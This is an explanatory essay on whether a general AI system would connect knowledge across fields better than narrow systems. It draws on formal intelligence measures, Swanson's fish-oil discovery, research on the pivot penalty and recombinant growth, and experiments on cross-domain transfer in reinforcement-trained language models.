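# Would general intelligence connect problems across fields in ways narrow AI systems cannot?

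## What does it mean to say that a general system would connect fields?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do tasks for which people need intelligence. Most of its early successes were narrow systems, programs that engineers build or train for a single domain. A domain is a body of problems with its own facts, methods and experts, such as structural biology or freight logistics. The usual example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A general system performs or learns tasks across many domains without anyone rebuilding it for each one. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI theorists Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

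Researchers call a machine that matches the breadth of human thinking artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term came into common use in the early 2000s, according to *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE. The goal dates to the 1950s, and researchers still have no agreed test for whether a system qualifies as AGI.

Much of what people expect from such a machine depends on its being competent in many fields at once. A biologist who works on vaccines seldom knows much about refrigerated transport or electricity prices, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins contains nothing about either. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described a "powerful AI" that outperforms leading experts in most fields, and people hope such a system would find links that specialists and single-purpose programs miss. That hope combines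 three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the other two. Knowing how today's broadest systems acquire their abilities helps to separate them.

### How a large language model learns

The closest things to general systems today are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes the probabilities with a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by adjusting these parameters to improve its output by some measure, usually in stages that use different measures.

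In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes an enormous quantity of text (websites, books, scientific papers, computer code). At each position, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to sort the text by subject. The same parameters predict the next token in a chemistry paper and in a shipping contract, which is the mechanical reason to suspect that what a model learns in one field could affect what it does in another.

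Supervised fine-tuning uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers collect requests with good answers and train the network to reproduce the answers. This turns a program that continues text into one that responds to instructions.

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a score for each attempt rather than a correct answer to copy. In a simple example from Legg and Hutter, a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds. With heavily biased coins, it may be better to guess 0 or 2, and a learner can discover this from its winnings without being told about the bias. For a language model, the attempt might be a proof or a program, and the score might come from an automatic checker or from people's ratings.

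"Training a model on mathematics" can mean having it read mathematics, having it copy worked solutions, or rewarding it for right answers. There is no reason to assume that all three have the same effect on how well it does chemistry.

### Transfer, recombination and joint planning

**Transfer** means that training or practice in one domain changes performance in another. For example, a model might practise mathematics and become better at finding faults in power grids. The cleanest test is to take two copies of the same model, give only one of them extra mathematics training, and compare how well they find faults in power grids. If the copy with extra training did better, that would confirm transfer in that case. Equal scores would count against it, and a worse score for that copy would show negative transfer, which also occurs. Some power grid problems are mathematics problems in different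 words, so a convincing test also has to show that the two domains really differ.

**Recombination** means solving a problem by joining existing knowledge from separate domains, as when a method astronomers use to clean up blurred images solves a problem that microscopists are stuck on. To confirm that an AI system can do this, we would want a case where the knowledge from both domains was on record, no expert had connected it, the system did, and a proof or experiment then verified the link. A case doesn't count if an earlier paper had already made the link, a person supplied it in the instructions, or it turns out to be false. A long list of suggested links is not evidence by itself, because links are easy to suggest.

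**Joint planning** means making decisions in several domains together because each one changes the best choice in the others. For example, a vaccine maker's best site for a factory depends on where the grid operator runs a new power line, and the best route for the line depends on where the factory goes. Suppose the factory and power line together cost 10 million if both are on the coast, 7 million if both are inland, and 15 million if they are apart. Once both parties have settled on the coast, neither can lower the total by moving alone, because that would raise it to 15 million. Finding the 7 million option requires someone to consider both decisions together.

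But the two could also find it by talking on the telephone, so the relevant test is to compare joint planning with separate planners who can talk to each other. The claim gains support if a single system gets better overall results than they do, but loses most of its interest if planners who exchange forecasts and prices do just as well.

A model could gain a great deal from transfer without ever proposing a new link between two fields. A search program that does no learning could achieve some recombination by matching papers from distant journals. An ordinary optimisation program can plan jointly across two domains once people have written down how the domains affect each other.

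### Two formal measures of generality

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine. They began by boiling down dozens of informal definitions to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part into mathematics, with the same set-up of actions, observations and rewards as in the coin game. The result is a single number for an agent π:

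Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

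The weighting expresses numerically Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the facts. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. Another problem is that no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a usable test.

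Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does superbly in one environment and fails in the rest. Even a crude program that keeps a table of what has worked so far would outrank it. That fits the everyday sense of "general". But the formula doesn't help much with the question of connecting fields, because it adds up results one environment at a time and ignores how the agent got them. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a gigantic look-up table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked. By the same reasoning, a set of narrow programs with a switch that always selected the right one would score the same as a single system with the same results.

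François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to this indifference to how a system acquired its skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can make a system skilled at any task they know in advance, either by building the solution in or by supplying unlimited practice. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

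Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account the system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that becomes more skilled is the more intelligent. He also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation includes telling cats from dogs in new photographs, while broad generalisation would let a robot make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met, which would presumably include applying a lesson from biology to logistics. In 2019 Chollet credited only humans, and possibly some other animals, with extreme generalisation, but he was writing before today's large language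 models, so his judgement doesn't settle what current systems can do.

Everyday intelligence may not come down to such efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts it only as one manifestation of intelligence, and Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide, not as the only right one. The definition does separate the two cases that the older formula treats alike, since a bundle of programs whose skills were acquired separately would score badly. Oddly, the formal version leaves out transfer. To keep the mathematics simple, Chollet has the system begin each task with only its built-in knowledge, so nothing learned on one task can help with the next. He notes that the scheme could be extended to lifelong learning.

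### What the "no free lunch" theorem proves

There is a mathematical argument that general systems are a mistake from the start. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that a search method that does better than others on one class of problems must do correspondingly worse on another. A related theorem shows that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every method of learning from examples gets 50% of unseen cases right, the same as a coin toss.

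The proof works by counting. Suppose a rule labels each of three patients ill or well, and a learner has seen the labels of two. Two possible rules remain, one that calls the third patient ill and one that calls the third patient well. If every rule is equally likely, the learner can do no better than guess. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, work through a larger case, in which an unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0. Most people would say the output is 0, but one of the functions that fit is a cubic formula that gives 9.

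The theorem's result depends on treating all problems as equally likely. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that nearly all of those problems are pure noise, with no pattern to learn. At most one string of bits in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. Real data are full of patterns. Goldblum and colleagues took tables about clicks on advertisements and about airline delays, rearranged them as if they were pictures, and fed them to networks designed for recognising images. The networks still learned rules that provably held up on new cases, although the tables have no spatial structure. Legg and Hutter had earlier made the same underlying point to a critic, replying that a theorem about equal weights does not apply to their measure because it gives simple environments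 more weight. The objection is common enough that *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) derives a version of the theorem for uneven distributions.

This refutes the claim that general learning is impossible, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a general system would connect fields. The experiment with the tables shows that one network design can learn several unrelated subjects, not that learning about airline delays helps with advertisements, let alone that anyone gains by combining the two.

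The theorem still has some force. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from it that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies the range of tasks, which seems right. Chollet makes a similar point about people, who find near-perfect short routes through a handful of points but do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb when the task is to find the longest route. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning how to learn, so without some initial bias, success on past problems carries no information about the next one. Expecting the methods of one field to work in another therefore requires an assumption about how the world is structured, though the record of science suggests that the assumption is fairly good.

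However, the theorem counts equally against a general system and a team of narrow ones, so it gives no reason to prefer either. *Odds Law* (2026) extends the proof to arrangements that divide a problem among several solvers, and shows that these also gain nothing under the same uniform average.

### The subtraction test

*Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?*, an essay that grew out of a course at the training organisation BlueDot Impact, proposes the subtraction test. Suppose people had every specific capability that AGI promises, but spread across separate narrow systems. Would they lose anything of value? The essay tentatively suggests that "generality" may be just a name for a long list of capabilities.

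The lost value may be efficiency, since a single system can share what it has learned across domains, while separate systems would each have to learn it again. But the essay notes that the largest models are very expensive to train and run, that specialised models are often far cheaper for their own task, and that training on everything can make a model worse at some things. The lost value could also be preparedness, since nobody can list in advance all the problems that will need solving. The essay replies that this is an argument for adaptability, which is one more capability for the list. That does not quite answer the worry about unforeseen problems, because a collection of narrow systems covers only the domains somebody thought of.

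The essay's most useful comparison is between a system with 1,000 capabilities and no transfer among them, and a system with 100 capabilities that each extend slightly beyond the domain where the system learned them. The second system is worth more only if success in one domain lets it succeed in a neighbouring domain, and then in the next. If this progress stops after a step or two, the first system may well be better.

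The result of the test depends heavily on what goes on the list. If "finds useful links between biology and logistics" is on it, the narrow systems have that ability by definition and nothing can be missing. A fair version gives each narrow system full competence in its own domain and lets people and software pass results between them, as several proposals for linking narrow systems would do. Transfer then loses most of its value, because each narrow system is already as good in its domain as the general one. It still matters for the cost of building a system and for domains that have no narrow system yet. Recombination keeps its value if useful links go unnoticed because nobody thinks to combine results that are already recorded, and joint planning does if too much information is lost in the messages between separate planners.

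The whole claim depends on what people would still miss if they had a narrow system for every known domain, each as good there as a general system, and could pass results freely among them. We would need to know which discoveries and plans they would miss, and how much those would be worth.

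## What do human specialists miss because knowledge is divided?

Published science already resembles a set of narrow experts who share results freely, since researchers know their own fields well and anyone with access to a good library can read what others have found. If useful links between fields still go unnoticed, then sharing results is not enough, and a system that had learned every field might find some of those links. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found the best-known example of such a link in the 1980s through a medical database and extensive reading.

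### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up, and the skin turns white and numb. By the mid-1980s a few papers had reported that people with the condition tend to have viscous blood, stiff red blood cells, and platelets (the cell fragments that start clots) that clump too easily. Other researchers, who had no particular interest in Raynaud's, had reported that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous, red cells more flexible, and platelets less prone to clump. Together, the findings suggest that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. Almost nobody read both sets of papers, and when Swanson published the idea in 1986, he knew of no one who had proposed it before.

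Swanson's name for such links was "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a review of his work, explains that he looked for pairs of literatures that complement each other but have no articles in common. Researchers call his procedure the A-B-C method. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later search tool, goes through the steps for Raynaud's:

1. Search the literature on the disease (C) for things that go with it, such as high blood viscosity. These are the B terms.
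2. Search for the B terms in papers that never mention Raynaud's, and see what affects them. Here the answer was fish oil (A).
3. Check whether any paper already discusses A and C together. If none does, the link may be new.

In open discovery, researchers start from a disease with no treatment in mind. In closed discovery, they already suspect a pair, such as fish oil and Raynaud's, and look for B terms that would connect them. This is much easier because they have only one pair to examine. *EpiphaNet* presents the Raynaud's case as an open search, but according to *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Swanson did not use open discovery in his best-known cases. If he already had fish oil in mind, the hardest step was coming up with that hunch, which he did before using the method to support it.

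The A-B-C argument is only a reason to run a trial, because fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks. In a letter to an information science journal, Swanson reported that doctors at Albany Medical College had tested fish oil on patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes the trial, in which 32 patients were randomly assigned to take either 12 capsules of fish oil a day or an olive-oil placebo. Neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was getting which. Fish oil helped patients tolerate cold for longer, but only those with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another disease behind it.

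That is a success, but the trial was tiny, and it's not clear that Swanson influenced it. The Albany report justifies the treatment mainly by the way these fatty acids help blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply, so the doctors may well have reached the idea independently.

Swanson's second famous case, published in 1988, linked magnesium to migraine through eleven separate B terms. For example, magnesium blocks the flow of calcium into cells, and doctors already used calcium-blocking drugs to prevent migraines. Magnesium can also suppress a wave of electrical silence that spreads across the brain in some migraine attacks. Later trials gave mixed results. Of two placebo-controlled trials published in 1996, one found that magnesium made attacks clearly less frequent and the other found no benefit. Some doctors now recommend it, partly because it is cheap and fairly safe.

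### How often do these searches work?

Nobody seems to have kept a reliable count of how many useful treatments or discoveries have come out of such searches. The rate is hard to estimate because designers usually test a new program by checking whether it can find Swanson's old links again. For instance, *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* describes a program that tries to rediscover the fish oil link from sentences published before 1986. Its other tests are magnesium for migraine and a link Swanson later proposed between Alzheimer's disease and the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin. A program can pass these tests by reaching answers its designers already knew. Finding out how many of its new suggestions are true would be much more expensive.

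*Extending the mutual information measure* illustrates the difficulty. Its program started from each disease and ranked everything connected to it through shared B terms. When it ranked candidates by the number of shared terms, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A statistical measure of how strongly the terms were associated did worse, ranking them 1,512th and 458th. A clinic that worked down the first Raynaud's list and tested ten candidates a year would have reached fish oil after about a century. Some of the candidates above it might also have been good, but the ranking didn't show which.

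The lists are so long because many B terms connect to nearly everything. If 2,000 substances affect inflammation and 500 diseases involve it, that one term generates a million possible treatments. Swanson showed that valuable links can go unnoticed in published papers, but picking them out took more than matching terms. Both of his famous cases fell inside medicine, where the papers share a database and much of their vocabulary, so they are weak evidence about links between fields as far apart as biology and logistics.

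### The burden of knowledge

According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, nobody read both sets of papers because scientific publishing has grown so much that each specialist has only a fragment of the whole. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, modeled how innovation changes as knowledge accumulates. Each new generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. People can respond by studying for longer or by mastering a narrower area, but both reduce what one person can achieve alone, so they rely more on teams. Jones tested six predictions of the model on records of individual inventors, and the data fitted all six.

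Another of his studies, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011), found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors produced their famous work rose by six years over the 20th century. They became less productive when young, but no more productive later in life. The age at which people finished their doctorates closely tracked this pattern. That fits the burden of knowledge, although universities could also have lengthened doctorates for other reasons.

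Specialisation could hide links between results. Suppose we divide knowledge into 10 equal areas and each researcher masters one. Two results picked at random have a 1 in 10 chance of falling within the same area, where one person might know both. With 100 areas, the chance is 1 in 100. The share of pairs that any one person could notice therefore falls as the number of areas grows. Most random pairs are worthless, so we can't work out from this how many good ideas are lost.

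A model trained on nearly all available text doesn't face this limit in the same way. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) says that people search close to what they know, while such a model has far more knowledge to combine. This makes him hopeful about AI's creativity, but he is more cautious about research as a whole, since choosing a promising direction is only one of the tasks it involves.

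### What happens when researchers change subject

If narrow expertise matters as much as Jones thinks, researchers should do worse when they work outside it. Hill, Yin and colleagues, including Jones, tested this in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025 as *The pivot penalty in research*. The final version covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, according to Academica's news summary, *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

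To measure a "pivot", Hill and colleagues counted how often a new paper cites each journal, and compared the counts with those for the same researcher's papers over the previous three years. Each set of counts forms a vector R, and the size of the pivot is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

Φ = 1 − (R_new · R_past) / (‖R_new‖ × ‖R_past‖)

Suppose a biologist's recent papers cited one journal three times and another four times. A new paper that cites the two in the same proportions scores 0. One that cites only the first journal scores 0.4, and one that cites neither scores 1. Patents don't cite journals in the same way, so for inventors Hill and colleagues used the technology codes of the patents each inventor cited.

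A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, and those with the largest only 2.2%. For patents, the rates were 8.0% and 3.8%. The gap narrows but remains when researchers are compared only with themselves. The smallest pivots had a hit rate 2.1 percentage points above the same person's other work, and the largest were 1.8 points below it. Large pivots did even worse among the top 1% and top 0.1% of papers, which is evidence against the theory that outsiders usually fail but occasionally make the great breakthroughs.

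The penalty has also grown over five decades. In his talk, Jones showed a steeper decline in impact for the 1990s than for the 1970s, and a still steeper one for the 2010s. Hill and colleagues found a penalty in 93% of the 154 scientific fields they examined, and a growing one in 88%.

Being unknown in a field seems to explain some of the penalty on newcomers' papers, but not most of it. When Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person published in the same journal, so that the audience stayed roughly constant, the penalty shrank by about 28%. Later patents were 43% less likely to cite the highest-pivot papers than the lowest-pivot ones. Investors also valued the highest-pivot patents 29% less, and they presumably care little about an inventor's standing among specialists.

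A harder problem is that people may change subject because their work is going badly. To address this, Hill and colleagues looked at researchers who had cited a paper that was later retracted, which gave them an outside reason to move. Compared with similar researchers, their average pivot grew by 2.5 percentage points and their hit rate fell by 0.4 points. Those who had repeatedly relied on the paper moved further, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 points. But a retraction could also damage the credibility of the work those researchers had built on the paper, which would lower their hit rate even if moving did no harm.

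The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained one evaluation of the working paper (Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the anonymous evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the method but thought that Hill and colleagues had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain the result, and questioned measuring distance by journal rather than by field.

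The last of these worries is the easiest to answer, because Hill and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with broader field labels. They also tried different periods for counting citations, but timing still deserves attention. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017) that highly novel papers take longer to gain recognition and look worse when citations are counted over short periods. Newcomers to a field can also fare worse themselves while benefiting others, if a mediocre paper of theirs introduces a method that specialists in the field then use well.

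The pivot penalty shows that people's work suffers when they move into areas far from their own, but it doesn't show that those areas contain good ideas. The same decline would appear if they contained many good ideas that newcomers lacked the skill to find, or if they contained very few.

### Unusual combinations

A paper can join distant fields without its author having changed fields, as when an experienced biologist borrows a technique from physics, so it helps to look at what papers combine. Brian Uzzi and colleagues did this for 17.9 million papers in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often the two are cited together across science with how often they would be by chance. Two biology journals might be cited together very often, while a biology journal and a shipping journal hardly ever would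 be.

Uzzi and colleagues found that the most successful papers mostly combined earlier work in very conventional ways, but included a few highly unusual combinations. Such papers were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited. Teams were 37.7% more likely than lone authors to insert unusual combinations into familiar material.

Hill and colleagues applied a similar measure to pivots. Researchers who moved far from their earlier work did produce more unusual combinations, but their papers lacked the well-established mixture of knowledge that people in the field routinely draw on. This suggests that newcomers are missing local knowledge, which helps to explain the penalty.

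Other studies find benefits in drawing on distant fields. *The Impact of Boundary Spanning Scholarly Publications and Patents* compared how distant a work's cited areas were with how often later works cited it. Among all patents, those citing nearby areas tended to have greater impact, while natural science papers showed a slight tendency the other way. But about 40% of the patents and 34% of the papers had received no citations in the data. When these were excluded, citing distant areas was associated with greater impact in both groups. These results suggest that work reaching across fields is more likely to be ignored but has more impact when it isn't. Feng Shi and James Evans (2023) likewise found that surprising combinations predict outsized impact, most often when scientists from one field bring a solution to readers in a distant one.

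These findings are hard to reconcile completely with the pivot study, where the largest moves did worst even at the very top. But the studies measure different things, and most of the evidence fits the reading that a distant idea is most useful to someone who also has deep knowledge of the field where it will be used. This helps the case for general systems, which might have both breadth and depth, but breadth without expert depth would probably reproduce the newcomer's problem. All these studies also rely heavily on citations, which don't show whether the research led to a cure or a working machine.

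### More combinations than anyone can test

In *Recombinant growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth on the assumption that new ideas come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a plain-language account of the model, describes the basic step as pairing two existing ideas and, with enough spending on research and some luck, getting a third. That third idea can then be paired with others.

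Suppose we have 100 ideas, and one in ten pairs of ideas produces a new one. The 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, so testing them all yields 495 new ideas. The resulting 595 ideas form 176,715 pairs. Testing the new pairs would add over 17,000 ideas, and the number of pairs would then exceed 150 million. But if researchers can test only 1,000 pairs a year, they get 100 new ideas a year, whether 5,000 pairs are waiting or 150 million. Weitzman concludes that our capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth, since the supply of possible ideas is practically inexhaustible.

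The growth economist Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones) extends this to combinations of any size, which he compares to recipes. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In his model, research consists of finding out how good these recipes are.

We should therefore want a general system to identify promising pairs, not just propose more of them. In the example with 1,000 tests a year, another million proposed pairs would add nothing, but raising the success rate from one in ten to one in five would double the number of new ideas. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) see the main promise of AI in this kind of guided search through huge numbers of possibilities. They divide research into four stages (generating questions, generating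 ideas, generating designs, and testing) and multiply the productivities of the stages together, so weakness in any one holds back the total.

Weitzman's model works out the consequences of an assumption that leaves a lot out. People don't pair ideas at random, for example. Benjamin Jones points out that a cook knows not to look in the spice rack for parts to build a rocket. But that judgement comes from expertise, and few people have it in two distant fields.

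### Why having both pieces isn't enough

Would someone who knows both fields see the connection? Psychologists have tested a small version of this question with a puzzle devised by the German psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way in, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour and are strong only there.

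In experiments published in 1980 and 1983, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read a story before trying the tumour problem. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country, but all the roads have mines that a large force would set off. He splits his army into small groups and sends them along different roads so that they arrive together.

About one student in ten found the solution without the story, compared with about three in ten of those who had just read it. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, the figure rose to roughly three-quarters. The students who needed the hint had learned everything required to solve the problem only minutes before, but they had not noticed that a story about soldiers was relevant to medicine.

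These percentages come from students solving a simple puzzle, so they aren't reliable estimates of how often scientists miss things. Experts often see past surface details that mislead beginners. Gick and Holyoak also found that students who compared two stories with the same underlying solution were more likely to apply it unprompted. Comparison seems to help people store the principle separately from details like the soldiers and roads. Still, the gap between three in ten and three-quarters shows that people can have the relevant knowledge and fail to retrieve it.

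Wide reading alone would therefore not guarantee that an AI system makes connections. For some years, language models had read nearly everything but made few notable connections. Agrawal and colleagues include making analogies fluidly in their definition of human judgement. They assume in their model, but do not show, that this judgement will remain hard for AI over about the next decade.

### Do teams and search engines already do this?

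A sceptic could accept everything so far and reply that science as a whole copes quite well with the burden of knowledge, even if individuals struggle with it. A biologist can hire a physicist, so neither has to know both fields. Review articles collect scattered results, conferences bring people together, and search engines find papers from any field in seconds.

Benjamin Jones's model predicts that people will respond to specialisation by forming teams, and they do. When COVID-19 arrived, Hill and colleagues found that papers on the disease had on average 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, and that these authors worked with new partners unusually often. Hardly anyone had been working on coronaviruses before the pandemic, but researchers from every field contributed, including economists and lawyers.

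But the pandemic also shows the limits of teamwork. The median COVID-19 paper had a pivot of 0.82, against 0.60 for other papers that year, meaning that its researchers had moved further from their earlier work. Papers by researchers who had moved a long way appeared in less influential journals than those by researchers already working on related topics. Larger teams and teams with new members did better overall, but the penalty remained within each group. Controlling for team size, funding, career stage and past productivity together reduced it only slightly. A team can bring together the right specialists, but someone must first suspect who they are, and each specialist must then explain enough of their field for the others to see what matters.

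Search engines have the same weakness, because they work extremely well only when someone has thought of the question. A doctor who searched for fish oil and Raynaud's together in 1985 would have found nothing, and could reasonably have concluded that there was no link. Reviews usually gather the papers on one question, so a review of Raynaud's treatments would have left out fish oil because no one had tried it.

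Newer tools don't automatically lead people beyond their own fields either. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published over three times as many articles as those who didn't, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. That may be due more to career incentives, or to established fields having the most data, than to any limit on what AI can do.

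Swanson's case supports both sides. He had no medical training and no general AI, only a database and a good method, so ordinary tools were enough for a capable person. But the papers had been available to every doctor, and it took an information scientist with an unusual hobby to connect them. The Albany doctors may have been about to reach the same treatment anyway. If so, the division of knowledge delayed treatment for Raynaud's patients only briefly. For most missed connections, nobody knows whether the delay lasts years or decades.

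## Does training in one field make an AI model better in another?

Transfer between fields is easier to test in AI models than in people, because researchers can give one copy of a model extra training in a single field and compare it with the original. Several groups have run such tests on language models since 2025. The models often improved in subjects outside the extra training, but the gains were uneven, some scores fell, and much of the improvement probably came from knowledge the models already had.

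### The basic experiment

The experiment requires a model with public parameters, so that outsiders can train it further. Researchers test the model on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. They then train it on domain A only, repeat the tests, and check whether its score in domain B has changed.

The groups all used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each training problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and an automatic checker scores each one, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then works out how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group:

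A = (answer's score − group's mean score) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training can therefore only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

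The need for an automatic checker also limits which subjects researchers can study. The experiments cover mathematics, programming, science exam questions and puzzles, all of which software can mark. None of them tests whether training a model on biology improves its performance in freight logistics.

### Which subjects gain from training in others?

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, each on 5,000 problems from one domain. In every logic problem, some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The problems in the puzzle domain were more varied. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

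| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training the model on logic puzzles about liars improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did. But only logic training greatly improved its logic score, raising it from 21% to 98%. The score was 33% or lower after each of the other three kinds of training, including mathematics.

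Some of these gains probably have little to do with the subject. The science test, GPQA, offers four options for each question, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, which suggests it often failed to give an answer the checker could read. After maths training it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing. It may simply have learned to finish its answers in the right format.

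Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar divide across six domains. They used Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and 3,000 training problems per domain. Mathematics, code and science gained from training in other domains. Logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output without running it) and questions about tables barely did. Even in mathematics and code, most of the benefit was on easier tests, and scores on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, improved much less. If that holds more widely, training in other domains helps least on the hard problems where people most want help.

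*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains from training on distant-looking tasks. Reasoning Gym is a collection of over 100 programs that generate fresh problems, so a model can't succeed by memorising a fixed set. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. There were also a few small losses. For example, algebra training lowered the score on a set of abstract pattern puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%.

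Training on games raised a model's algebra score by 22 points, although the model hardly learned to play. In a related experiment, practice on some games raised its score on a game it hadn't seen from 0 to only 3.3%. Skill at games therefore seems unlikely to explain the gain in algebra. The practice may instead have taught the model something more basic, such as working through a problem in steps before answering.

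### When training in one subject does harm

A model uses the same parameters for every subject, so changes that help with one can damage another. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on two kinds of mathematics: competition-style problems and Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on the competition problems raised the model's average puzzle score from 9% to 24% but lowered its average coding score from 67% to 61%. Training on Countdown instead raised the puzzle score to 21% but lowered the coding score to 30%.

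Li and colleagues conclude that training in mathematics helps with puzzles and hinders coding, but the coding results are mixed. After training on the competition problems, the model improved from 70% to 82% on one coding test and fell from 65% to 39% on another. Both tests involve writing short programs, so both scores should have dropped if the training had damaged the model's ability to program. The researchers showed the model three worked examples before each question on the test where it got worse and none on the other, so perhaps the training changed how it responds to examples.

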